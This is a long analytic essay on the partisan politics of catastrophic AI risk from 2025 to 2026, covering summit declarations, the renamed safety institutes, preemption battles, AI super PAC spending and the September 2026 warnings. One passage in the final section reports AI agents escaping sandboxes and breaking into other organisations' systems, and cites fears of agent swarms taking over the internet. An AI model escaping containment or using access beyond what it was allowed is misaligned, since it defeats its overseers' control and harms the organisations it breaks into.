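The signatories of the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI promised to narrow the digital divide, study AI's energy use and effect on jobs, and support a dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but they did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were risks to "information integrity".

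Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. Six participants in the Bletchley summit are not on the list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

Reuters and the Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no official reason at the time for not signing the summit declaration. CSIS wrote that American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand but plausible, because it matches Vance's speech and the Republican platform. None of the reported objections concerns the declaration's few words about safety.

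Britain gave the opposite reason. A government spokesperson told reporters that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with "harder questions" about national security. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a Labour minister, repeated this in reply to a question in the House of Lords. She added that Britain agreed with much of the statement and had signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

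Many observers doubted Britain's explanation for not signing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government would disagree with. Downing Street insisted that "this isn't about the US". But Trump had just announced steel tariffs that Britain was trying to avoid, and UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

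The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, also urged countries not to sign, because it thought the statement was too vague and unambitious. A country could therefore refuse to sign because it wanted less attention to AI's dangers or because it wanted more, so the two missing signatures do not by themselves show that those governments dismissed catastrophic risk.

### The renamed institutes

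Three days after the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Conservatives had founded it in 2023 to test advanced models. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The release also announced a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. Officials wrote that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

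Trade journalists took this as a retreat. *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, in Computing, linked the new name to Britain's refusal to sign in Paris and predicted that the institute would focus on cybersecurity and crime. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the defence partnership, arguing that frontier models would themselves be a security risk if armed forces came to depend on them.

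Kyle's statement to Parliament ten days later is better evidence of whether the institute would still study catastrophic risk. "Security" usually means protection against an attacker, whereas "safety" also covers accidents and systems acting in ways nobody intended, so the new name could have been a reason to stop studying loss of control. But Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, cited Bengio's report and told members that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said the government must not ignore this and that the institute would be critical to the work. By mid-2026 the institute had moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and defined its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". Its work did change, since it gained a crime team and would not work on bias, but Britain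 continued to study the most serious dangers.

The American institute went through a similar change in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet the centre's new duties included testing how useful models were for cyberattacks and for making biological or chemical weapons. It also had to evaluate rival countries' AI systems, a task its predecessor had not emphasised.

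Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the centre still convenes the international network of safety institutes. It also quotes April 2025 guidance in which Trump's budget office told federal agencies to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" and to protect civil rights. So the administration mostly avoided the old vocabulary in names and speeches, where voters and foreign governments would notice it, but kept some of it in instructions to civil servants.

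Jacobson and colleagues treat the renaming as one sign that AI policy had become more partisan. The new name does seem to reflect how the government saw itself, but it is weaker evidence about the government's technical work, because it shows little about which tests the staff run or whether anyone acts on the results. The repeal of Biden's order was a clearer substantive loss, because the order had required developers to hand over their test results and the centre then had to rely on companies' cooperation.

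### From Paris to New Delhi

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It admitted around 300,000 people, and the Brookings researchers found it closer to a trade show than a policy conference. The joint declaration is mostly about spreading AI's benefits. The version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and the relevant chapter is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

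| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions catastrophic harm | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions problems of control | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the word "safety" | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Joined | Did not sign | Joined |
| Britain | Joined | Did not sign | Joined |
| China | Joined | Joined | Joined |

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration. Fortune (2026) reports that it came out a day later than expected. Published counts of endorsers differ slightly. The embassy lists the EU, a United Nations agricultural fund and 87 countries, including Russia, Iran and Cuba.

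The same American administration thus refused the Paris statement and accepted the Indian one a year later. Neither was binding, so some other difference must explain the change. The Indian text omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which had reportedly annoyed American officials in Paris, and does not promise to support new institutions at the United Nations. It uses "voluntary" ten times. Brookings concludes that the United States may accept loose cooperation as long as nobody proposes binding rules or a new international body.

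Britain's signature on the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for rejecting the Paris statement. The declaration is no clearer on global governance, and it contains nothing on national security beyond a general remark that security matters. If those were Britain's real objections in 2025, it should have refused again. Britain made the same choice as the United States at all three summits, once under a Conservative government and twice under Labour. Three decisions can't prove that it was following the United States, but they make Downing Street's denial less convincing.

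American language had also hardened since Paris. Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House science office, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that renaming the summits from safety to action to impact was progress but perhaps only "cosmetic", because too many international meetings kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He complained of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", which he said become excuses for bureaucracy and increase the danger of tyranny. He also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

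Kratsios mentioned "speculative risks" in the same speech as climate and equity, two issues that Democrats emphasise and neither of which is about losing control of AI. This gave Republicans a reason to hear a warning about AI as another argument from the environmental or racial left. He did accept that the public needed safeguards to trust AI, and he listed protecting children, workers and intellectual property among the administration's aims, but he did not list preventing catastrophe.

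AI companies shifted their focus along with governments. At the Seoul summit, they had promised frameworks for managing severe risks. In New Delhi, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, the first of their two new commitments was to produce evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity.

### Party, competition or dislike of international rules?

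Outside the United States, governments did not divide along ideological lines over whether to sign the Paris text. Britain's centre-left Labour government refused, while the right-wing governments of Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Giorgia Meloni in Italy, both of whom got on well with Trump, signed. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every member government's delegation had voted to endorse the text four days before the summit opened.

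Economic competition explains the change of agenda better, because it led governments of every party to talk about investment instead of danger. Ursula von der Leyen, the centre-right president of the European Commission, told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced a plan to raise €200 billion. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that Europe was having second thoughts about its strict rules. Macron also wanted less red tape, but he defended regulation, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward".

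Further evidence comes from the consultation before a United Nations dialogue on AI in July 2026, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only kind of participant to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Participants chose to write in, so they were not a representative sample. Still, the division was between governments and everyone else, and a government of any party wants its country to have a share of a growing industry.

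Rivalry with China helps to explain why Vance wanted to build AI quickly. DeepSeek had released its cheap model weeks before Paris, and DW notes that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in response. Vance warned his audience that buying technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". But the rivalry does not explain why he refused to sign the Paris statement, since the United States had signed the Bletchley declaration alongside China and signed another with it in New Delhi.

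Dislike of multilateral rules best explains the American refusal. It accounts for Washington's objections in Paris, its acceptance of a voluntary text in New Delhi, and its decision to send only working-level officials to the United Nations dialogue. But that dislike is itself partly partisan. Americans had divided by party over the United Nations, climate policy and diversity programmes long before they had to think about AI. Biden's officials put safety testing in the same order as civil rights, and European governments put it in the same statement as sustainability, which made it easy for Republicans to reject them all together. The early state laws on AI had followed the same pattern.

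Britain's government passed from right to left in July 2024, six months before the American government moved the other way. The new administration in Washington cancelled its predecessor's main AI policy within hours. Britain's Labour government kept the institute that the Conservatives had founded, though it renamed it, and in Twycross's letter it still promised legislation on AI. Lord Effingham, who had asked why Britain refused to sign in Paris, was a Conservative. Nothing in this exchange suggests that either British party had adopted or rejected catastrophic risk as its issue.

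The lists of signatories from Paris and New Delhi are still weak evidence about parties abroad. Opposition parties don't sign these declarations, so the lists can't show whether British, French or Indian legislators disagree by party about how likely a catastrophe is. They show only that a change of governing party doesn't always produce a break like the American one.

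## State laws, campaign money and divisions inside each party

Votes in Congress show divisions inside a party more clearly than summit declarations do. In 2025 Congress twice considered preemption, a federal rule that would override or block state laws on AI. President Trump, his AI adviser David Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas supported it. Republicans controlled both chambers, but the proposal failed both times because too many of them objected.

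### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was there. More than 20 states, some led by Republicans and some by Democrats, had already passed AI laws, according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025). Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that such a clause would block at least 200 of these laws, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars.

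In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, so that states regulating AI would risk losing funds. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the party's leaders to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who campaigns on children's safety online, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. Because of the late negotiation, reports disagree about the length of the ban the Senate rejected. Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation* describes a ten-year ban, while Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) describes a five-year one.

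The margin of the vote to remove the ban exaggerates the opposition to it. Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban. Because all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the ban, four Republican votes were enough to defeat it. The roll call shows that some Republicans objected strongly, but not how many.

Opposition to the ban on state AI laws is poor evidence of a politician's views on catastrophic AI risk. A governor who wanted to keep a law on deepfakes had to oppose the whole ban, and so helped make California's SB 53 possible, whether or not he thought AI might escape human control.

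### The second attempt and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump endorsed the plan. Scalise dropped it in early December, saying the defence bill wasn't the best place for the language.

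*Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, from the AI politics newsletter Transformer, credits both defeats to an unusual coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. They all opposed blocking state rules without a strong federal replacement. The article concluded that preemption without such a replacement was "dead in the water".

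Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), can't repeal a state law, so it relies on lawsuits and money:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the remaining federal broadband money.
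- Other agencies had to consider giving certain grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
- Two federal regulators had to examine whether existing or new federal rules could override state ones.

The order describes state regulation as a burden on business and a source of "ideological bias". The only example it names is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. It doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and the word "safety" appears once, in an exemption for laws protecting children. But it also targets laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The administration could try to use that provision against SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, since both mainly require disclosure.

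The exemption for children looks like a concession to Republicans who had helped defeat the ban. It is legally narrow because, like the exemptions for data centre rules and states' own use of AI, it applies only to a bill that Trump told his advisers to draft. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud (Fortune, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

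In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, leading developers would undergo an audit every six months, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. A safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft divided Democrats because it would have limited the states' power to regulate AI, even though it placed stricter duties on frontier developers.

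### Republican and Democratic factions

Republicans who favour fast development, including Sacks, Cruz and Scalise, argue that the United States is in a race with China and that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies down. Their Republican opponents object for several different reasons.

Greene's objection was constitutional: "States must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI." Blackburn's concerned children, and also musicians, whose voices Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri worried about workers. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said Trump needed to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement. Toscano blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on Sacks, whom he called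 "a representative of Big Tech", another source label and one that is damaging among populists.

Few of these objections mention extinction or loss of control, though some Republicans do raise these risks. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped organise the conservative Tea Party movement, founded the Alliance for Secure AI that year to warn people about advanced AI, using different advertisements for different political audiences.

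State Republicans kept regulating AI after Trump's order. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He instead campaigned against AI money and technology "oligarchs", and won a June 2026 contest for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). If Trump's signal had settled the question for his party, Fiefia should have struggled with Republican voters. One state race can't refute the theory of party cues, but together with the two defeats in Congress, it suggests that Trump's support for preemption was a weaker cue than his position on older issues.

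Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Some work with the industry or accept many of its arguments. Trahan was willing to suspend state laws, and Newsom and Hochul had both insisted on milder rules than their legislatures passed. Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for the industry's largest political committee, used to advise Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

On the party's left, Sanders called for a halt to the construction of new data centres. Abdul El-Sayed, then seeking the Democratic nomination for Senate in Michigan, proposed public ownership and governance of AI. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, wrote that his plan went much further than the RAISE Act, which it called "comparatively weak". Halting construction would slow AI development, which would help those who want a pause because of catastrophic risk. But many supporters of a halt are worried about electricity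 bills, water or jobs, so their support doesn't show what they think of that risk.

### "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires who he said had spent $1 billion turning Americans against the technology. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz's grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, replied that it funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about the risks.

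The funding was concentrated, but Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, so it includes technical research as well as campaigning. As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in censorship, economic growth and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of donations.

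The label "doomer" also didn't fit the people defeating Sacks's policy. They included seventeen Republican governors, who were not acting on Moskovitz's behalf, and Greene, who was defending states' rights. Calling opponents doomers may have helped discredit safety researchers among Republicans, but it didn't address the objections of conservatives who disliked AI for other reasons.

Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he again attacked the doomer mindset and warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. He left his White House post on March 26 but became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, whose members include Marc Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence.

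The industry also directed the charge personally at Alex Bores, the Democratic co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Vlasto told Weigel that Bores was serving the effective altruism movement. Ars Technica's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Vlasto and his colleague Zac Moffatt accusing Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation". Bores said they were "searching for a boogeyman". His bill had support beyond one faction, including the votes of most Republicans in New York's Senate.

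### The rival committees

Vlasto's committee, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the committee's methods and several of its people to the cryptocurrency industry's campaigns, especially to the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. In 2024, the crypto committee Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars rewarding friendly candidates in both parties and punishing critics.

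Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) list the main donors and sums from election filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation; one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
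| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Arms | One for each party | One for each party |
| Largest target | Bores: more than $8.1 million against | Bores: about $15 million in support |

The filings don't show everything. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's reporting. Anthropic gave its money on condition that the nonprofit not use it for elections, but the gift could still free up the nonprofit's other money for that purpose.

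Meta funded two super PACs of its own, according to *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025). A conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future supported Republican Senate candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, wanted stronger AI rules.

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that up to June 2026, committees that wanted stricter AI rules spent nearly $28 million, while those that wanted lighter ones spent about $22 million. These figures don't fit industry critics' frequent description of the spending as a flood of money against regulation. Both sides depended heavily on rich people and companies in the same industry.

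### The Bores primary

Bores was far from the favourite when Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat him. By the Democratic primary of June 23, 2026, his race had become the most expensive of the AI campaigns. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two main networks, 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Rogelberg's total of $27 million is higher, apparently because it includes other groups that supported Bores.

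Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so the $8 million that Leading the Future spent did not keep a supporter of AI regulation from winning. On election night Lasher told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash against them brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode AI wants AI regulation, which gave Calvin a reason to describe the race this way, but Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) also concluded that the heavy advertising had mainly raised Bores's profile.

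The effect of the attacks still can't be isolated, because Bores had about twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and Lasher had $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The attacks may have lost Bores some votes, with the publicity and friendly advertising winning him more than he lost. His close second place is equally consistent with that and with the attacks having had no effect.

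### The November results

The committees became more cautious after June. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and feared for their jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. AI super PACs spent $79 million in total across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle.

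White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, tracked campaign spending race by race. The table shows seven contests in which AI committees spent money, in some cases only in the primary.

| Race | AI committee's spending | November winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network: over $4 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
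| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
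| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Published sums differ for some races. In South Carolina, White has nearly $4.1 million and Stan $4.8 million.

Republicans lost six of the seven races, including one in which the group favouring stricter rules had backed the Republican. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night, so a committee that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose whatever its position on AI. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters preferred one side's AI policy to the other's.

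The evidence that voters disliked data centres is stronger. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Chow says anger about them helped Democrats. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Committees can also make their record look better than it is by backing likely winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which it backed a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its advertised success rate of about 92% therefore mostly reflected its choice of safe seats. Leading the Future borrowed Fairshake's methods and also spent mainly in safe seats, so any win rate it announces deserves the same scepticism.

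Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat. He beat Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat endorsed by Pelosi, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reports at least $18 million in spending behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan. Those totals do not measure AI money, and Wiener was also better known and had started earlier. Writing the country's most disputed AI safety bill did not end his career, at least in a city where both finalists were Democrats.

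### What the money was for

Both main networks deliberately supported candidates of both parties. A committee that wants a national AI law needs votes from whichever party controls Congress, and it would lose influence if AI became a purely partisan issue. Public First had the same incentive, which is why it helped Ricketts, a conservative Republican, in his primary. The donors disagreed about regulation, but not yet neatly along party lines.

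The advertisements often avoided AI. Before the attacks on him began, Bores predicted in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that his opponents wouldn't "come after me on AI" because the public supported safety rules. He was largely right. Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. That accusation was far more useful in a Manhattan Democratic primary than one of sympathy for effective altruism.

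When the industry did advertise about AI, it tailored its message to the audience. A nonprofit linked to Leading the Future told policymakers in advertisements that national standards would protect children and jobs. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The Kansas advertisement associated regulation with the Democratic left, which is closer to a party cue than anything in the campaign against Bores. But the group spent only about $81,000 there, and its candidate, Roger Marshall, lost.

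No race in 2026 properly tested whether being called a doomer loses a candidate votes. The industry called Bores an effective altruist when talking to reporters, but voters mostly heard about Palantir. Many voters might not have known what the effective altruist label meant. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by the Democratic research firm Blue Rose, cited by Rogelberg, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th of 39. For most candidates, a position on AI was probably too minor to decide an election.

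The committees' intended audience may have been politicians, who are more attentive than voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a centre-left technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the committees were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future wanted legislators who regulated AI without the industry's agreement to expect an expensive fight, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

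Election results can't show whether the threat of campaign spending kept legislators from introducing AI bills. The bills they did introduce suggest that the threat wasn't working well. By September 2026, state legislators were pursuing measures on frontier-model safety and independent audits, and the industry's campaign against state rules was losing force, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

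## The September 2026 warnings and how far positions had sorted

Until the autumn of 2026, Republican leaders' signals to their party on AI were mostly about overriding state laws, keeping regulation light, and building faster than China. On September 14, seven weeks before the midterm elections, President Trump addressed the danger itself, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX".

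His posts make that month a rough test of the theory of party cues. If politicians take their beliefs from party leaders, Republicans who had worried about AI should have gone quiet or changed their minds.

### From the first warning to the "hoax" posts

The warnings followed a summer of security failures. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also left test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

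On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two current employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his shares in the company when he left, which is a good reason to think he was sincere, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

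The heads of the laboratories followed within days. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like those behind the July attack could take over the entire internet. ABC News reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him that weekend, and that Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

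Trump first responded in Ireland on September 13, when he blamed "negative forces" for raising things that wouldn't happen. He posted repeatedly the next day, comparing the warnings to the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and climate change, all of which he calls hoaxes. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked why business leaders would request regulation that could bankrupt them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

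The accusation did not fit the events well, because the warnings had come from AI companies and their staff. But the list of hoaxes placed a new subject among old grievances, a kind of party cue that Republicans knew well. David Sacks, who had earlier blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", had already suggested with his podcast co-hosts that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election. During a public interview, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, put a phone call with Trump on speaker and agreed with him that people were too alarmed.

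### Republicans who broke with Trump

Within four days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the television network MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarises the interviews. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described AI systems that might become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually side with Trump, disagreed with him more mildly.

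Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, went further than most, saying that Amodei's essay had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Rogers was a Trump ally in a swing state, and a group that promotes AI spent about $1 million supporting him, so neither his party nor his backers gave him an obvious reason to say this.

Republicans who agreed that the danger was real still disagreed about what to do, as the table shows.

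| Republican | On the danger | On what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley | Is investigating AI's "existential risk" | Mandatory federal testing and legal liability |
| Mike Rogers | Amodei's warning convinced him | Slow development down |
| Senator Thom Tillis | "It's not a hoax" | Let industry draft rules first, then make some of them law |
| Senate leader John Thune | Is working on a bill about catastrophic risks | Make companies test for such risks and report them |
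| House Speaker Mike Johnson | Calls predictions of human extinction overstated | Let companies police themselves |

Johnson defended Trump by narrowing the claim, saying the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Someone can accept this and still think that AI might kill millions of people, or that extinction is possible but unlikely. So even the Speaker didn't quite repeat Trump's statement that all such fears are a hoax.

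The interviews are weaker evidence of a broad break than the headline suggests. A dozen or so Republicans is around 5% of the about 270 who sat in Congress. MS NOW chose which lawmakers to ask, and they could decline to answer. "Taking the risks seriously" could refer to hacking or fraud rather than extinction, although Kennedy was clearly talking about loss of control. Tillis was retiring, so he didn't have to worry about another primary.

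But contradicting a president of one's own party shortly before an election is somewhat risky, and most of these lawmakers did it under their own names. If Trump's cue had worked as the theory predicts, reporters should have struggled to find lawmakers willing to do so.

### How clear was the cue?

Trump's influence on policy is harder to judge than his influence on belief, because Republican leaders held similar views on policy before he posted. Johnson had rejected an emergency moratorium the day before, arguing, as Sacks did, that laboratories worried about speed could slow themselves down. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), published on the morning of September 14, before Trump's posts, describes both men's arguments, so their agreement with him on regulation can't be an effect of those posts.

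The cue also became less clear over time. On September 29 Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Huang, Musk, and the leaders of Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee at each company to examine the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's suggestion that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

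Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). By early December, the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a proposed licence for advanced models would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

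A Republican who wanted to follow Trump could cite the posts to dismiss the danger, or the accord to support independent audits. Political scientists who study cues would expect signals this inconsistent to have a weak effect. September 2026 is therefore good evidence that one emphatic statement didn't bring Republican politicians into line, but weaker evidence about what would happen if Trump and the party's congressional leaders all repeated the same message for a year.

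### The Democratic split over a pause

Democrats were quicker to call for action. By September 11, three days before the "hoax" posts, dozens of members of Congress had responded to the warnings. Solender describes them as mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. The parties already differed in public alarm before Trump blamed Democrats for it.

Their proposals had little in common. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee with the power to demand documents and testimony. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to create one if his party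 won.

Some Democrats rejected the warnings. The senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special AI committee, partly so that their own staff wouldn't have to learn the subject. Counting supporters of the AI committee would therefore overstate how many Democrats feared a catastrophe.

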